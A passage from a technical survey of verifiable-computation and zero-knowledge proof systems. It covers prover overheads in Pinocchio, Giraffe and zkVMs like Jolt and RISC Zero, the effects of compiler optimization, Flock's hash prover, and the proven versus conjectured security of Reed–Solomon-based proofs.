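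Generality made setup much longer. Pinocchio saves the verifier 93 milliseconds per product and breaks even after about 6,000 products, which implies a setup of nine or ten minutes. TinyRAM's setup takes nine months, roughly 40,000 times as long. A 2017 paper by Wahby and colleagues on Giraffe, a later system, cites the same survey for a much lower TinyRAM break-even point of more than 90,000 products. That would imply a setup of only a few hours, which does not fit the survey's nine months.

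Break-even points also depend on the benchmark. In the 2013 version of the survey, Walfish and Blumberg used 150 × 150 matrices of 32-bit numbers, which the full-precision routine multiplied in 50 milliseconds. Ginger needed 4.5 million products to break even on that benchmark, over four times as many as in the later version. Most of the difference comes from the later version's slower baseline, which raised the time saved per check from 32 to 89 milliseconds.

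### Memory, branches and loops

Ordinary programs read and write memory, branch, and repeat loops an unpredictable number of times. Pantry (2013) extended Zaatar and Pinocchio to programs with stored data by having the prover hash the data at every access. According to Walfish and Blumberg, this made a memory access take tens of thousands of times more work than a basic arithmetic operation. Branches also added unnecessary work, because a circuit for one particular program has to contain the logic for every branch, including those the program never takes. In Walfish's example, a statement with four possible outcomes needs circuitry for all four.

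Buffet (2015) borrowed TinyRAM's more efficient way of checking memory but kept circuits tailored to each program. It could handle nearly all of C, but not function pointers or "goto" statements. Walfish compared it with Zaatar and TinyRAM on matrix multiplication, merge sort and string search, and reported an improvement of about two orders of magnitude. He also said that all three were terrible compared with ordinary execution, and that some results were extrapolations because not every system could run the input sizes used in the comparison.

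Memory limited the size of the computations that the first systems could handle. Walfish put the largest feasible computation at about 10 million gates, with a setup of 10 to 30 minutes. Wahby and colleagues report a limit of 10 to 16 million operations for libsnark, an optimized implementation of Pinocchio's method, on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. Multiplying two 250 × 250 matrices takes about that many operations.

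This cap made it almost impossible for the verifier to save time. Checking a libsnark proof took at least 6 milliseconds, or about 16 million cycles on a 2.7-gigahertz processor. Checking was therefore faster than running the original computation only if that computation contained more than 16 million native operations, and libsnark could not prove anything that large. Modular arithmetic was the exception, since each operation takes an ordinary processor many cycles.

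Researchers already knew how to get around the memory limit by splitting a computation into pieces and proving that the proofs of earlier pieces were valid. But Wahby and colleagues estimate that early implementations of this idea made the prover up to a million times slower. When asked after his talk about removing the cryptography, Walfish guessed that doing so would cut the running time by about a factor of 100, but said he was making the number up. The prover would still have had to do the polynomial arithmetic, and would have run out of memory at the same point. Walfish wanted another thousandfold improvement in both proving and setup.

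### Counting every cost at once

The break-even points above leave out the prover's work. Wahby and colleagues included it and found that proofs could still save resources when a slow trusted chip checks a fast untrusted one. A government might use this arrangement if it distrusts the few factories able to make the most advanced chips and its own factory is decades behind. Wahby and colleagues compared the arrangement with a slow trusted chip that does the whole computation itself.

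The gap between the two technologies can make up for the prover's overhead. A chip's energy use falls roughly with the cube of its smallest feature size, so going from 350 nanometres to 7 nanometres cuts the energy per operation by a factor of about 125,000. An overhead of 10⁷ would still have exceeded this saving, but CMT's was low enough not to.

Zebra (2016), the first of these designs, uses CMT for this reason and because CMT suits hardware. Wahby and colleagues had spent several months trying to build a chip for the methods behind Zaatar and Pinocchio, but gave up because each stage of those provers works on the entire computation at once. CMT works layer by layer, so different parts of the chip can run in parallel.

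In detailed simulations, Zebra beat the baseline only when the technology gap was more than a decade and the computation consisted of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications in a finite field. It roughly matched the baseline on a 1,024-point number-theoretic transform and did two to three times better on larger ones. For 8,192 points, the trusted verifier used about 17,000 microjoules for its calculations and the prover about 150. The prover did far more work, but each operation took so little energy that its share of this total was under 1%.

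Zebra's overhead figures still left out the setup. Its verifier needed fresh precomputed data for every run, and the design assumed that a trusted party would regularly deliver a hard drive full of it. Wahby and colleagues call this assumption "preposterous" in their 2017 paper on Giraffe, a system that counts the work of the prover, the verifier and the setup together. Giraffe runs many identical copies of a computation in parallel. The setup takes about as much work as executing one copy, so in a large batch it adds little per copy.

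Giraffe used less energy than the baseline once it ran about 30 copies of a computation, almost regardless of how large each copy was. With enough copies, it used three to five times less. Giraffe also handled computations up to 500 times larger than Zebra could on a chip of the same area. In a program that matched patterns in images, Giraffe's compiler selected the parts worth proving and left the rest to the trusted chip. The program then used a fifth of the baseline's energy.

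These savings are in energy, and the result was less favourable when Wahby and colleagues included the cost of making the chips. The prover's chip grows with the size of the computation, so a design that saves energy can still need more silicon for the same speed. Wahby and colleagues also write that a buyer who trusts a modern processor should probably run the program directly on it instead of using either system.

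### What the researchers expected

In 2013, Walfish and Blumberg predicted that real systems would use proofs to check cloud computations "in the near future," and thought the remaining gap of a few orders of magnitude might close in a few years. They dropped that prediction from the later version of their survey and expected only that some real applications would appear. Applications have since appeared, mainly on public blockchains. Solberg's overhead of 41 to 50 for a language model came 13 years after the first prediction.

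## Virtual machines that prove ordinary programs

A zkVM extends TinyRAM's idea of building one circuit for a whole processor instead of one for each program. A developer writes a program in an ordinary language such as Rust, compiles it for a simple processor and gives it to the prover, without writing any equations. The processor usually uses RISC-V, an open instruction set that standard compilers support. All six zkVMs that Wen and colleagues tested use it.

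### From a compiled program to one proof

Suppose the compiled program takes ten million instructions. A 3-gigahertz processor that completes one instruction per cycle finishes it in about 3 milliseconds.

The prover first runs the program in an emulator and records every step. In *Evaluating Compiler Optimization Impacts on zkVM Performance*, Gassmann, Chaliasos and colleagues (2025) timed 58 unoptimized programs on two zkVMs. The average emulation time was 7% of the average proving time on RISC Zero and 19% on SP1.

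With 100 columns, the stretched trace of this program would take 8 gigabytes. Most zkVMs therefore cut the trace into segments, or shards, and prove each one separately. A segment often has about a million steps, according to a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the developer of a zkVM called Jolt. With 2²⁰ steps per segment, this program needs ten segments of up to 839 megabytes each, which ten machines could prove at the same time.

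Within a segment, the prover must show that every step ran an instruction from the program. *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) describes how the prover looks up each instruction in a separate, fixed table of the compiled code. If the instruction at address 1,000 adds 7 and 5, a lookup shows that the table has that instruction at that address. Equations show that the result is 12 and that the next row continues at address 1,004.

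The prover must also show that each load returns the value last stored, for example with the sorted copy described earlier. Segments add to this work because each one must start with the memory the previous one left. RISC Zero divides memory into one-kilobyte pages and loads a page when a segment first touches it. Gassmann and colleagues report that loading or saving a page takes about 1,130 cycles, while reading from a loaded page takes one. A program that reads one number from each of 1,000 pages therefore spends about 1.13 million cycles on loading, which is more than a full segment.

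a16z crypto's *FAQ on Jolt’s initial implementation* gives a breakdown for Jolt as of April 2024. The prover spent about a quarter of its time looking up the results of instructions and a quarter on memory and registers. The other half went to fetching and decoding instructions and to the remaining equations.

The prover now has ten proofs, which together are ten times as long as one and take ten times as long to check. In early 2024, SP1 could not merge such proofs. Its segments had 2¹⁹ steps and each produced a proof of over 500 kilobytes, so the example program would have needed 20 proofs, or more than 10 megabytes.

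Recursion solves this problem. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the prover can prove that it checked two segment proofs and that the second segment started in the state where the first ended. This merges the two proofs into one, so nine merges reduce ten proofs to one.

Merging can take longer than proving the segments. In its 2025 announcement of the zkVM Airbender, ZKsync reports 21.8 million cycles per second for the first layer of proofs on one GPU, but only 8.5 million from start to finish. If merging accounts for the whole difference, it takes 61% of the total time.

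Recursion also slows down the segment proofs. SP1 hashed its tables with Poseidon2, a function designed to be easy to prove. a16z crypto estimated that BLAKE3 would do this hashing three to four times as fast and speed up the whole prover by about 30%. But the merging step would then have to prove more than 500 kilobytes of BLAKE3 hashing for each segment, which takes far more work than proving Poseidon2 hashing.

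Nair, Thaler and Zhu (2025) describe a version of Jolt that avoids recursion. It proves long programs in much less memory without merging any proofs, and they expect it to take well under twice as long as ordinary Jolt.

### Generality and precompiles

A zkVM does extra work because its circuit has to handle any instruction at every step. Solberg's hand-built BLAKE3 circuit proves the function's mixing step with 80 columns. Basic RISC-V has no rotate instruction, so a compiler builds each of the four rotations from two shifts and an OR. The mixing step takes at least 22 instructions: six additions, four XORs and twelve for the rotations. At 50 to 100 columns per instruction, a zkVM records 1,100 to 2,200 values, or 14 to 28 times as many as the hand-built circuit.

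RISC-V also handles the large numbers in digital signatures inefficiently, because it has no instruction for adding with a carry. *Native rollups*, a discussion on an Ethereum research forum, says that emulating one takes five times as many operations as on common processors. RISC Zero and SP1 also lack native floating-point arithmetic, so programs have to emulate it.

A precompile gives a frequent operation its own circuit. When the program needs a hash, it calls the precompile instead of running thousands of instructions, and the prover links the inputs and outputs of the call to the main trace. SP1's developers reported that, without GPUs, SP1 was 4 to 28 times faster than RISC Zero. a16z crypto attributes any speedup beyond about fivefold to better precompiles. Some proof systems, such as Binius, are also well suited to hashing. Binius works in binary fields, which are built from the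 bits 0 and 1 and so handle bitwise operations directly. It proves a SHA-256 hash of 2,048 bytes in 103 milliseconds, according to PSE's *report q1*.

Precompiles help only with operations chosen in advance. They cannot use the program's memory, and passing data in and out takes work, so they do little for programs that mix many kinds of operations. Developers also have to write the equations by hand, which zkVMs were meant to make unnecessary. Users must trust those equations, since one missing check can allow a false statement to pass verification. *The path to secure and efficient zkVMs*, by Justin Thaler of a16z crypto (March 2025), calls hand-written precompiles without formal verification "almost certainly riddled with bugs."

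Proving speed also depends on the proof system, so a hand-built circuit is not always faster to prove. a16z crypto's *Jolt gets a 6× speedup* compares Jolt with Plonk, a widely used prover for circuits. In August 2025 Jolt needed fewer than 800 field multiplications per instruction, while Plonk needed at least 800 per gate. Processors repeat the same few instructions millions of times, and Jolt's lookups exploit this repetition. Plonk cannot exploit repetition even in circuits that have it. But a hand-built circuit could use Jolt's methods too. a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* (September 2026) accepts that a general zkVM will never match hand-tuned provers, just as an ordinary processor cannot match a chip built for one task.

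### The million-fold estimate

In March 2025, Thaler estimated that proving a program with a zkVM took almost a million times as much work as running it directly. The estimate compares processor cycles for proving and for direct execution. It leaves out GPUs and precompiles, which can make a prover 50 times faster without improving the proof system.

The derivation dates from April 2024, in a16z crypto's *A new era in SNARK design*. Jolt's commitments then took about 100 elliptic-curve operations per instruction. Each operation took about six multiplications of 256-bit numbers, and each multiplication about 150 cycles on a 32-bit processor. Commitments made up a fifth of the proving time, so the total was

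5 × 100 × 6 × 150 = 450,000 cycles per instruction.

On one thread of a laptop running at about 4 gigahertz, Jolt proved 9,000 instructions per second, or one every 440,000 cycles. SP1 took up to twice as long, an overhead of up to 900,000, and RISC Zero took about six times as long, an overhead of about 2.7 million. The round figure of one million therefore fits the faster zkVMs of the time.

The 2²⁰-step example earlier had an overhead of only about 3,600. Part of the gap comes from the baseline, because the example assumed three cycles per instruction and Thaler assumes one. RISC Zero also committed to over 8,500 bits per instruction, or about 270 columns instead of 100. Adjusting for both raises the example's overhead to about 28,000, and RISC Zero's blow-up factor of 4 roughly doubles it again. A factor of almost 50 remains. The example omitted lookups, equations and merging, and it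 assumed well-tuned code, whereas RISC Zero's developers had concentrated on GPUs.

Others estimated the overhead of the same zkVMs at as little as 100,000 times by comparing the energy GPUs used for proving with the energy ordinary processors used to run the program. a16z crypto accepts this measure for blockchain proving services, but its own estimate, based on processor time, was five million times or more.

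Thaler set targets for speed and memory. He expected a few zkVMs to reach the first speed and memory targets in 2025 and the second speed target by early 2027. The next table compares these targets with Jolt's published results.

| Target | Requirement | Jolt in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed stage 1 | Overhead of at most 100,000 on one thread, without precompiles | Met in August 2025 |
| Speed stage 2 | Overhead of at most 10,000, proofs up to 256 kilobytes, checks within 16 milliseconds | Close, but not shown |
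| Speed stage 3 | Overhead under 1,000, with automatically generated and formally verified precompiles | Not met |
| Memory stage 1 | Stage 1 speed in under 2 gigabytes, with zero knowledge | Not met |
| Memory stage 2 | Stage 1 speed in under 200 megabytes | Not met |

Jolt's own developers say it met speed stage 1. In August 2025, they reported over a million cycles per second on 32 cores, or about 31,000 per core, against a target of 30,000 for a 3-gigahertz processor. The overhead of other zkVMs was still about one million times, according to a16z crypto.

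The September 2026 version of Jolt proves over two million cycles per second on a laptop's processor and over ten million with the laptop's GPU. a16z crypto puts Jolt's overhead at "roughly 10,000x," but its announcement doesn't include a single-threaded speed. In 2024, Jolt's prover ran ten times as fast on sixteen laptop threads as on one. If that ratio still holds, one thread now proves about 200,000 cycles per second, an overhead of about 20,000x at 4 gigahertz. The proofs are under 100 kilobytes, well within the stage 2 size limit, but the announcement doesn't include a checking time.

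Memory use is further from its target. Jolt needs about 200 bytes per cycle, so 2 gigabytes are enough for ten million cycles, the length of the 3-millisecond program from the start of this section. Thaler's limit is supposed to hold even for runs of many trillions of cycles. In September 2026, Jolt still lacked zero knowledge.

In January 2026, a16z crypto's *3 ways crypto goes beyond crypto in 2026* predicted that by the end of the year a single GPU would be able to prove a processor's work as fast as the processor runs. The laptop GPU proved ten million cycles per second, which was still 300 times too slow to keep up with a 3-gigahertz processor, although data-centre GPUs are much more powerful.

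Thaler treats all these speeds as tentative until someone has formally verified the code that checks the proofs, because fixing some bugs will probably make provers slower. Some of that work has begun. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026) describes efforts to verify components of RISC Zero and of Plonky3, a library that SP1 uses.

### What compilers do to proving time

Since a zkVM proves compiled code, a better compiler can shorten proving time. Gassmann and colleagues tested this with LLVM, the toolkit behind many standard compilers. They compiled their 58 programs without optimization, with each of 64 optimizations on its own, and at six standard levels that combine many of them. The standard levels improved proving time by an average of 55.5% on RISC Zero and 51.1% on SP1.

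The most useful single optimization was inlining, which copies a small function into the place that calls it, saving the instructions for the call. It improved proving time by 22.4% on both zkVMs. But several optimizations that make code faster on an ordinary processor made proving slower.

| Change to the program | On an ordinary processor | When proving |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a division with shifts and additions | 3.5 times as fast | 40% slower on RISC Zero |
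| Splitting one loop into two | About 8% faster | 5% slower on SP1 |
| Replacing a branch with arithmetic | 2.2 times as fast | 18% slower on RISC Zero, 7% on SP1 |

An ordinary processor takes much longer to divide than to shift or add, but in a zkVM every instruction takes about the same amount of proving. A single division is therefore faster to prove than a series of simpler instructions. Splitting a loop helps a processor keep data in its fast cache, but a zkVM has no such cache and must prove twice as many instructions for counting and jumping. Removing a branch spares a processor the delay when it predicts the wrong path. Because a zkVM doesn't predict branches, removing one only adds arithmetic to prove.

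Proving time depended mainly on the number of instructions a program executed. Across versions of the same program, the average correlation between the two was 0.95 on RISC Zero and 0.90 on SP1. Loading and saving memory pages also affected proving time. An optimization that moves calculations out of loops made one program take 2.7 times as long to prove on RISC Zero, because it increased the cycles spent on paging by 444%.

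Gassmann and colleagues then changed fewer than 100 lines of LLVM to suit zkVMs, for example so that it no longer treats division as slow. At the highest standard optimization level, the emulator ran 4.6% faster on average on RISC Zero and 1% faster on SP1. Proving improved less, with only 8 of the 58 programs proved more than 1% faster on RISC Zero. One program took 27% longer to prove on SP1 because the new code needed 20 segments instead of 16, and therefore more merging.

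Searching for the best combination of optimizations for each of eight large numerical programs improved proving time by an average of 17% over the highest standard optimization level. The search also found a version of one program that took 59% fewer cycles, but only because SP1 had stopped halfway through. SP1 still produced a proof that passed the check, a bug that its developers have since fixed.

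Optimization can raise the overhead ratio even when it reduces proving time, because it often speeds up the ordinary program by more. Removing the branch in the table makes the ordinary program 2.2 times as fast but the RISC Zero proof 18% slower, so the overhead rises by a factor of 2.6. For developers who want a short wait, proving time is a more useful measure than the overhead ratio.

### Proving that a compiler did its job

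A person who downloads a program usually cannot tell whether it came from the published source code. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, addressed this by running a small C compiler inside RISC Zero. The proof shows that this compiler turned source code with a given hash into a given output. They proved the compilation of 200 randomly generated programs and 52 files from two widely used cryptographic libraries. They also tampered with the source, the compiler and the output and tried to reuse old proofs, but the check rejected every attempt. These tests show that a proof no longer matches after a file is changed, but they do not test for bugs in RISC Zero itself.

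For the random programs, the median times were 0.0092 seconds to compile normally, 78.91 seconds to compile with a proof and 49.88 seconds to check the proof. Proving took about 8,600 times as long as normal compilation, on a machine with two GPUs. Ron and Monperrus stress that checking was always faster than proving, but it still took about 5,400 times as long as compiling the program again, which a user who has the source and the compiler can do instead.

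Checking took 48 seconds for even the smallest proofs and never more than 69, although the proofs, which include the compiled output, ranged from 0.26 to 114 megabytes. The prototype therefore probably spends most of that time on preparation that is the same regardless of the proof. Without this preparation, the median check would still take about 2 seconds, roughly 200 times as long as recompiling. The proofs also grew in proportion to the source code, as they would if the prototype kept a separate proof for each segment. Merging the segment proofs would reduce their total size and probably the checking time, but would add to the 79 seconds of proving.

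Each user would spend 50 seconds checking the proof to avoid 9 milliseconds of recompiling. Ron and Monperrus argue that a slow proof is worthwhile when many people check it, but here every additional check would add to the time lost.

Larger programs could change this. If a build took 100 seconds and a merged proof still took 50 seconds to check, each user would save 50 seconds. At an overhead of 8,600, sharing the proof would reduce total work once more than about 17,000 people checked it. A popular Linux distribution could have that many users, but the proof would take ten days to produce.

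Two computers often produce different programs from the same source because their tools or settings differ. Ron and Monperrus present proofs as a way around this, but both sides must first agree on the exact compiler file that runs inside the zkVM. A user who has that file and the source can run the compiler in an ordinary RISC-V emulator and get the same output without a proof.

The proof is more useful to someone who cannot see the source. A software company could let an auditor examine its code and publish the code's hash, then give customers a proof that their copy of the program was compiled from that code. Customers cannot recompile the code themselves, so a 50-second check may be acceptable. The proof would have to be zero-knowledge to keep the code secret. Ron and Monperrus did not need this property because all their source code was public.

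## How newer proof systems cut the work, and what they give up

Even the fastest zkVMs of 2026 take roughly 10,000 times as long to prove a program as the program takes to run. Flock, a specialised prover released the same year, takes less than 250 times as long to prove hash functions as they take to run. Its overhead is lower partly because it gives up generality and partly because it uses newer arithmetic that other provers share. Most of these newer methods make proofs longer or suit only some kinds of program.

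### Smaller prime fields

Elliptic-curve provers compute modulo a prime of about 256 bits, because smaller curves would be too easy to break. Every value takes 32 bytes, even a 0-or-1 flag, and one multiplication takes about 50 instructions. Hash-based commitments work over any large enough field, so designers can choose a prime that fits a machine word.

| Field | Prime p | Longest ordinary transform |
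|---|---|---|
| Goldilocks | 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1 | 2³² |
| BabyBear | 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1 | 2²⁷ |
| KoalaBear | 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1 | 2²⁴ |
| Mersenne-31 | 2³¹ − 1 | 2 |

Shrinking field elements from 256 bits to 31 cuts the amount of hashing eightfold, and a multiplication takes only 3 or 4 cycles. The Mersenne-31 prime, p = 2³¹ − 1, has the simplest arithmetic. Because 2³¹ equals 1 modulo p, a processor can reduce a long product by cutting it into 31-bit pieces and adding them. But a transform of length n works only if n divides p − 1, and the largest power of two that divides p − 1 is 2. Provers that use this field therefore work with the 2³¹ points on a circle instead.

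Small fields make it harder to state a computation correctly. A sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can reach 2²⁹, and some sums inside a language model can reach 2³⁰. A 256-bit field has room for any such sum, but 2³⁰ is close to p, the 31-bit prime that Solberg uses. If a sum could exceed p, a result that was wrong by exactly p would satisfy the equations, so Solberg had to prove bounds for every equation in Sable.

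### Binary fields

Even a 31-bit field wastes space when each element holds a single bit. Xie and Liu estimate in *Almost optimal succinct arguments for Boolean circuit on RAM* that turning each bit into a field element makes a proof take over 100 times as much memory and time.

The smallest binary field has two elements, 0 and 1. Addition is XOR and multiplication is AND. The prover can pack 128 bits into one element of a larger binary field, which has 2^128 elements and also supplies the random challenges. A technique called ring-switching connects claims about the packed elements to claims about the separate bits. The XOR of two 32-bit words took 64 extra columns and 67 equations in a prime field, but in a binary field it is an addition and needs no new columns.

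Ordinary arithmetic is harder in binary fields, however. Adding two 32-bit integers takes 31 ANDs to work out the carries. Multiplying two 8-bit integers the schoolbook way takes about 120 ANDs, compared with one multiplication in a prime field. Binary fields therefore suit hash functions, but prime fields are better for the matrix products in a language model. Sable and FlashProve both use prime fields.

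### Fewer columns and smaller values

With the sumcheck protocol, high-degree equations need neither a larger blow-up factor nor helper columns. They only add a few numbers to the prover's message in each round. For the degree-eight equation in the earlier example, the prover commits to 200 numbers per step, instead of 206 with helper columns or 800 without them.

Sumcheck doesn't remove every transform. Most sumcheck provers still encode their columns with a Reed–Solomon code before committing to them, and this encoding was the largest item in the example's estimate.

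Sumcheck also shortens lookup arguments. Papini and Haböck found a way to avoid LogUp's columns of reciprocals and running totals. The prover adds LogUp's fractions in pairs with the rule

a/b + c/d = (ad + bc)/(bd),

then adds the results in pairs, and so on until one fraction is left. This needs no division. The verifier starts from the last fraction and uses sumcheck to work back, layer by layer, to the original columns. For a zkVM with 100 ordinary columns and three lookup checks, this cuts the committed data by about a fifth.

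LogUp has its own problem in small fields, because it counts lookups modulo p. If a program looks up the same wrong value, a, exactly p times, the terms add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero, and the check misses the error. With a 256-bit prime, no program could run long enough for this to happen. Solberg's trace for a text of 16,384 tokens contains about 700 billion lookups, over 300 times p, so Sable splits them into chunks of at most 2³⁰ and checks each chunk separately.

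Without the reciprocals, the prover commits only to values from the program itself, most of which are small. This helps elliptic-curve provers the most, since committing to a number below 2¹⁶ takes about a sixteenth of the work of committing to a 256-bit number. In a 31-bit field, a small value takes as much space as a large one, but only a quarter as much as an extension-field entry. In a binary field, a one-bit value can be stored in a single bit.

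Small values also speed up sumcheck. Sable works in the small field only until the first random challenge. Newer algorithms keep most of the work in the small field for several rounds, but to use them, Sable's equations would need extension-field coefficients, which would cancel much of the benefit.

### Flock

*Flock* (Bünz, Rothblum and Wang, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a prover for large batches of the same Boolean circuit, such as the core step of a standard hash function, which processes one block of data. On a single core of an Apple M4 Max laptop, Flock proves about 82,000 such steps per second for BLAKE3, 42,000 for SHA-256 and 30,000 for Keccak. According to Rothblum, the overhead is about 170 for SHA-256 and 245 for Keccak.

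Boolean circuits help because standard hash functions consist mostly of bit operations. XORs and rotations are linear, so the prover can fold them into its equations without committing to their results. The main work left is to prove that the AND of two long bit strings is correct, and Flock is optimized for this check. Flock takes about 1.5 microseconds per BLAKE3 step on ten cores. Solberg's BLAKE3 circuit, which uses a 31-bit field and runs on a large GPU, takes 2.8 microseconds for the equations alone.

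Batching also saves other work. Every copy of the circuit is identical, so Flock doesn't need the memory checks of a zkVM, and the verifier has to examine only one copy. The gain from batching disappears for small jobs. *BinarySpartan* (Setty, 2026) reports proving the SHA-256 hash of a single 2-kilobyte message in 6.2 milliseconds, 4.2 times faster than Flock, which implies about 26 milliseconds for Flock. At Flock's batch rate, a single core would prove the message's 33 SHA-256 steps in 0.8 milliseconds. On large batches, BinarySpartan matches or exceeds Flock's peak speed.

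The figure of 250 depends on a slow baseline. Rothblum explains that the comparison doesn't use the processor's special instructions for SHA-256 and Keccak and computes the hashes one at a time. The SHA-256 figures imply a baseline of about 7 million steps per second. If the special instructions made hashing four times as fast, the overhead would rise to about 680.

Prover overhead also doesn't account for proof length, verification time or security level. For example, Flock draws its challenges from a field with 2^128 elements, which is slightly too small for 128-bit security.

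### How many rows the verifier must open

The code rate ρ is the length of a column divided by its length after encoding, so a blow-up factor of 2 means a rate of 1/2. Suppose a forger commits to a column, and no allowed polynomial matches more than a fraction a of its entries. Each random query misses the forgery with probability at most a, and t queries all miss it with probability at most aᵗ. Each query therefore adds −log₂ a bits of security.

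The value of a depends on how bad a column must be for the test to reliably reject it. Mathematicians have proved that the test works up to the Johnson bound, where a is about √ρ. *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity* (Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi, 2026) explains why this is a natural limit. Whatever code the prover uses, only a few polynomials can match the same column in more than about a √ρ fraction of places. At rate 1/2, √ρ is 0.71 and each query adds half a bit of security, so 100 bits take 200 queries. At rate 1/4, each query adds one bit, so 100 queries are enough.

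A lower rate means more work for the prover. The next table applies the earlier estimate to the 2²⁰-step program with 100 columns. It counts only the opened rows and their neighbouring hashes, and leaves out the folding steps.

| Code rate | Bits per query | Queries for 100 bits | Opened data | Prover overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 200 | 214 kB | 3,600 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 100 | 110 kB | 7,200 |
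| 1/8 | 1.5 | 67 | 76 kB | 14,400 |
| 1/16 | 2 | 50 | 58 kB | 28,800 |

The first step down in rate shortens the proof by 104 kilobytes and the last by only 18, although each step doubles the prover's work. Systems that need a fast prover will usually use rate 1/2, even though the proof is longer.

Provers can also replace some of the queries with a puzzle, known as proof of work or grinding. Before the prover learns which rows to open, it has to find a number that, hashed together with its commitments, gives an output starting with g zero bits. This takes about 2^g attempts. The puzzle adds g bits of security because an honest prover solves it once, while a forger has to solve it again every time it tries for a luckier set of rows.

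Sable opens 153 rows at rate 1/2 and uses a 30-bit puzzle. Opening the rows provides about 76 bits of security and the puzzle adds 30, for a total of about 106. Solberg reports 103 bits after a full analysis. Without the puzzle, Sable would have to open 60 more rows to get the same security. Solving the puzzle takes about a billion hashes, which would take one processor core about two and a half minutes at the SHA-256 speed above, but a GPU far less.

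### Proven and conjectured security

For years, many provers opened only half as many rows as the Johnson bound requires. Their designers assumed that the test also worked for much lower values of a, almost down to ρ, a limit called capacity. The test can't work below capacity, because every column has some polynomial that matches it in a fraction ρ of its entries.

| Limit of the test | Status in early 2025 | Queries at rate 1/2 | Queries at rate 1/4 |
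|---|---|---|---|
| Only one polynomial can match, a = (1 + ρ)/2 | Proven | 241 | 148 |
| Johnson bound, a = √ρ | Proven | 200 | 100 |
| Capacity, a = ρ | Conjectured | 100 | 50 |

The conjecture concerns the random merging of columns. The verifier tests one merged column, which is reliable only if, when any original column is far from every polynomial, the merged one almost certainly is too. Cryptographers call this property a proximity gap. Without it, errors in two columns could cancel and go undetected.

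In November 2025, several groups disproved the conjecture in its strongest form. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) refuted versions that supported FRI and three of its successors, DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR. According to zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps*, this made some parameters close to capacity unsafe but left the large region between them and the Johnson bound unresolved. Provers could move just outside the unsafe region, which made proofs 2 to 3% longer, or return to the Johnson bound, which doubled both proof length and checking time.

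According to zkSecurity, either change has almost no effect on proving time, which depends mainly on the code rate. That is true of a single proof, but a zkVM that merges its segment proofs also has to prove every query the verifier makes. ZKsync's figures for Airbender suggest that merging takes up to 61% of the total time. If doubling the queries doubled the merging work, the whole proof would take up to about 1.6 times as long.

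Systems that kept their old settings lost more security. In December 2025, Kadianakis warned in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, written on behalf of the Ethereum Foundation, that an advertised 100 bits of security "might actually be 80." Starknet's *Benchmarks Report* gives 96 bits for RISC Zero and 100 for SP1 and OpenVM. Thaler had already written for a16z crypto that 100 bits was the bare minimum for anything of value, and that some deployed systems fell short. Other cryptography normally uses at least 128 bits.

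The foundation then asked zkVM developers to stop relying on conjectures. Its targets were 100 bits of proven security with proofs of at most 600 kilobytes by May 2026, and 128 bits with at most 300 kilobytes by the end of that year. The second target is hard because it requires more security in half the space, and at rate 1/2, going from 100 to 128 bits takes 56 more queries. Kadianakis expected developers to meet it with shorter commitments such as WHIR, some grinding and better-organised recursion.

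### New proofs with impractical constants

The foundation also offered the Proximity Prize for settling what remained of the conjectures, and *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) set out the main challenges. By September 2026, mathematicians working with AI had proved much of what prover designers had assumed. *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Jeronimo, 2026) showed that proximity gaps over prime fields hold to within any fixed distance of capacity. This doesn't contradict the earlier disproofs, because the known counterexamples over prime fields lie in a narrow band next to capacity that shrinks as the columns get longer.

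Provers can't yet use this result to open fewer rows. The probability that merging hides an error is at most n^c/q, where n is the length of the encoded column, q is the size of the field and c depends on the distance from capacity. Jeronimo doesn't give a useful value for c. If it were 10, a column with 2^21 entries would need a field of at least 2^310 elements for 100 bits of security, compared with the 2^124 or 2^248 that Sable uses. The theorem also applies only to sufficiently long columns, and Jeronimo doesn't claim a useful threshold for their length.

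The new proofs don't apply to binary fields, because they need a field built on a large prime. Other work from 2026 rules out a comparable general bound for the sets of points that binary-field provers commonly use. Flock and similar systems are therefore unlikely to go much beyond the Johnson bound, however much the constants improve.

In August 2026, the 128-bit security of deployed systems still depended on conjectures, according to the Ethereum Foundation's post *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration*. The post announced a public contest in which AI agents try to raise the proven security of one set of parameters to 128 bits, with a computer checking every proof.

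### When the field is too small

Opening more rows doesn't reduce the probability that merging hides an error. Chiesa, Weissenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Affine Combiners for Reed-Solomon Proximity Gaps*, point out that the classical bound on this probability is n/q, where n is the number of entries and q is the number of elements in the field. With 2²⁰ entries and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the bound is 2⁻¹⁰⁸. A prover in Flock's field would therefore have at most 108 bits of proven security at this length, however many rows are opened. Designers can switch to a larger field, as the Ethereum project leanVM did with 192 bits, but this makes the arithmetic slower and the proof longer.

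A forger can exploit ordinary merging, which combines two columns f and g into f + zg using one random number z. Suppose the columns, each with n entries, fall two matches short of passing the test. The forger can arrange the remaining entries in pairs so that each pair supplies the two missing matches for a different value of z. The forgery then passes for about n/2 of the q possible values of z.

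Chiesa and colleagues use two random numbers, α and β, and multiply the entry of g at point x by α + βx. Two extra matches at chosen points then fix both α and β. There are only about n²/2 pairs of points but q² choices of α and β, so this forgery almost never works. For 2²⁰ entries at rate 1/4, they prove an error of about 2^-122, 14 bits better than the classical bound. Adding a puzzle of 3 to 5 bits to each round brings the error below 2^-128.

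The verifier has to tolerate one mismatched entry, which has almost no effect when there are a million entries. In a small test protocol, the new method allowed a 136-bit field instead of a 160-bit one, which cut the prover's reply from 80 to 68 kilobytes. A complete system would still need an analysis of how the errors from all its rounds add up.

### Longer proofs for faster provers

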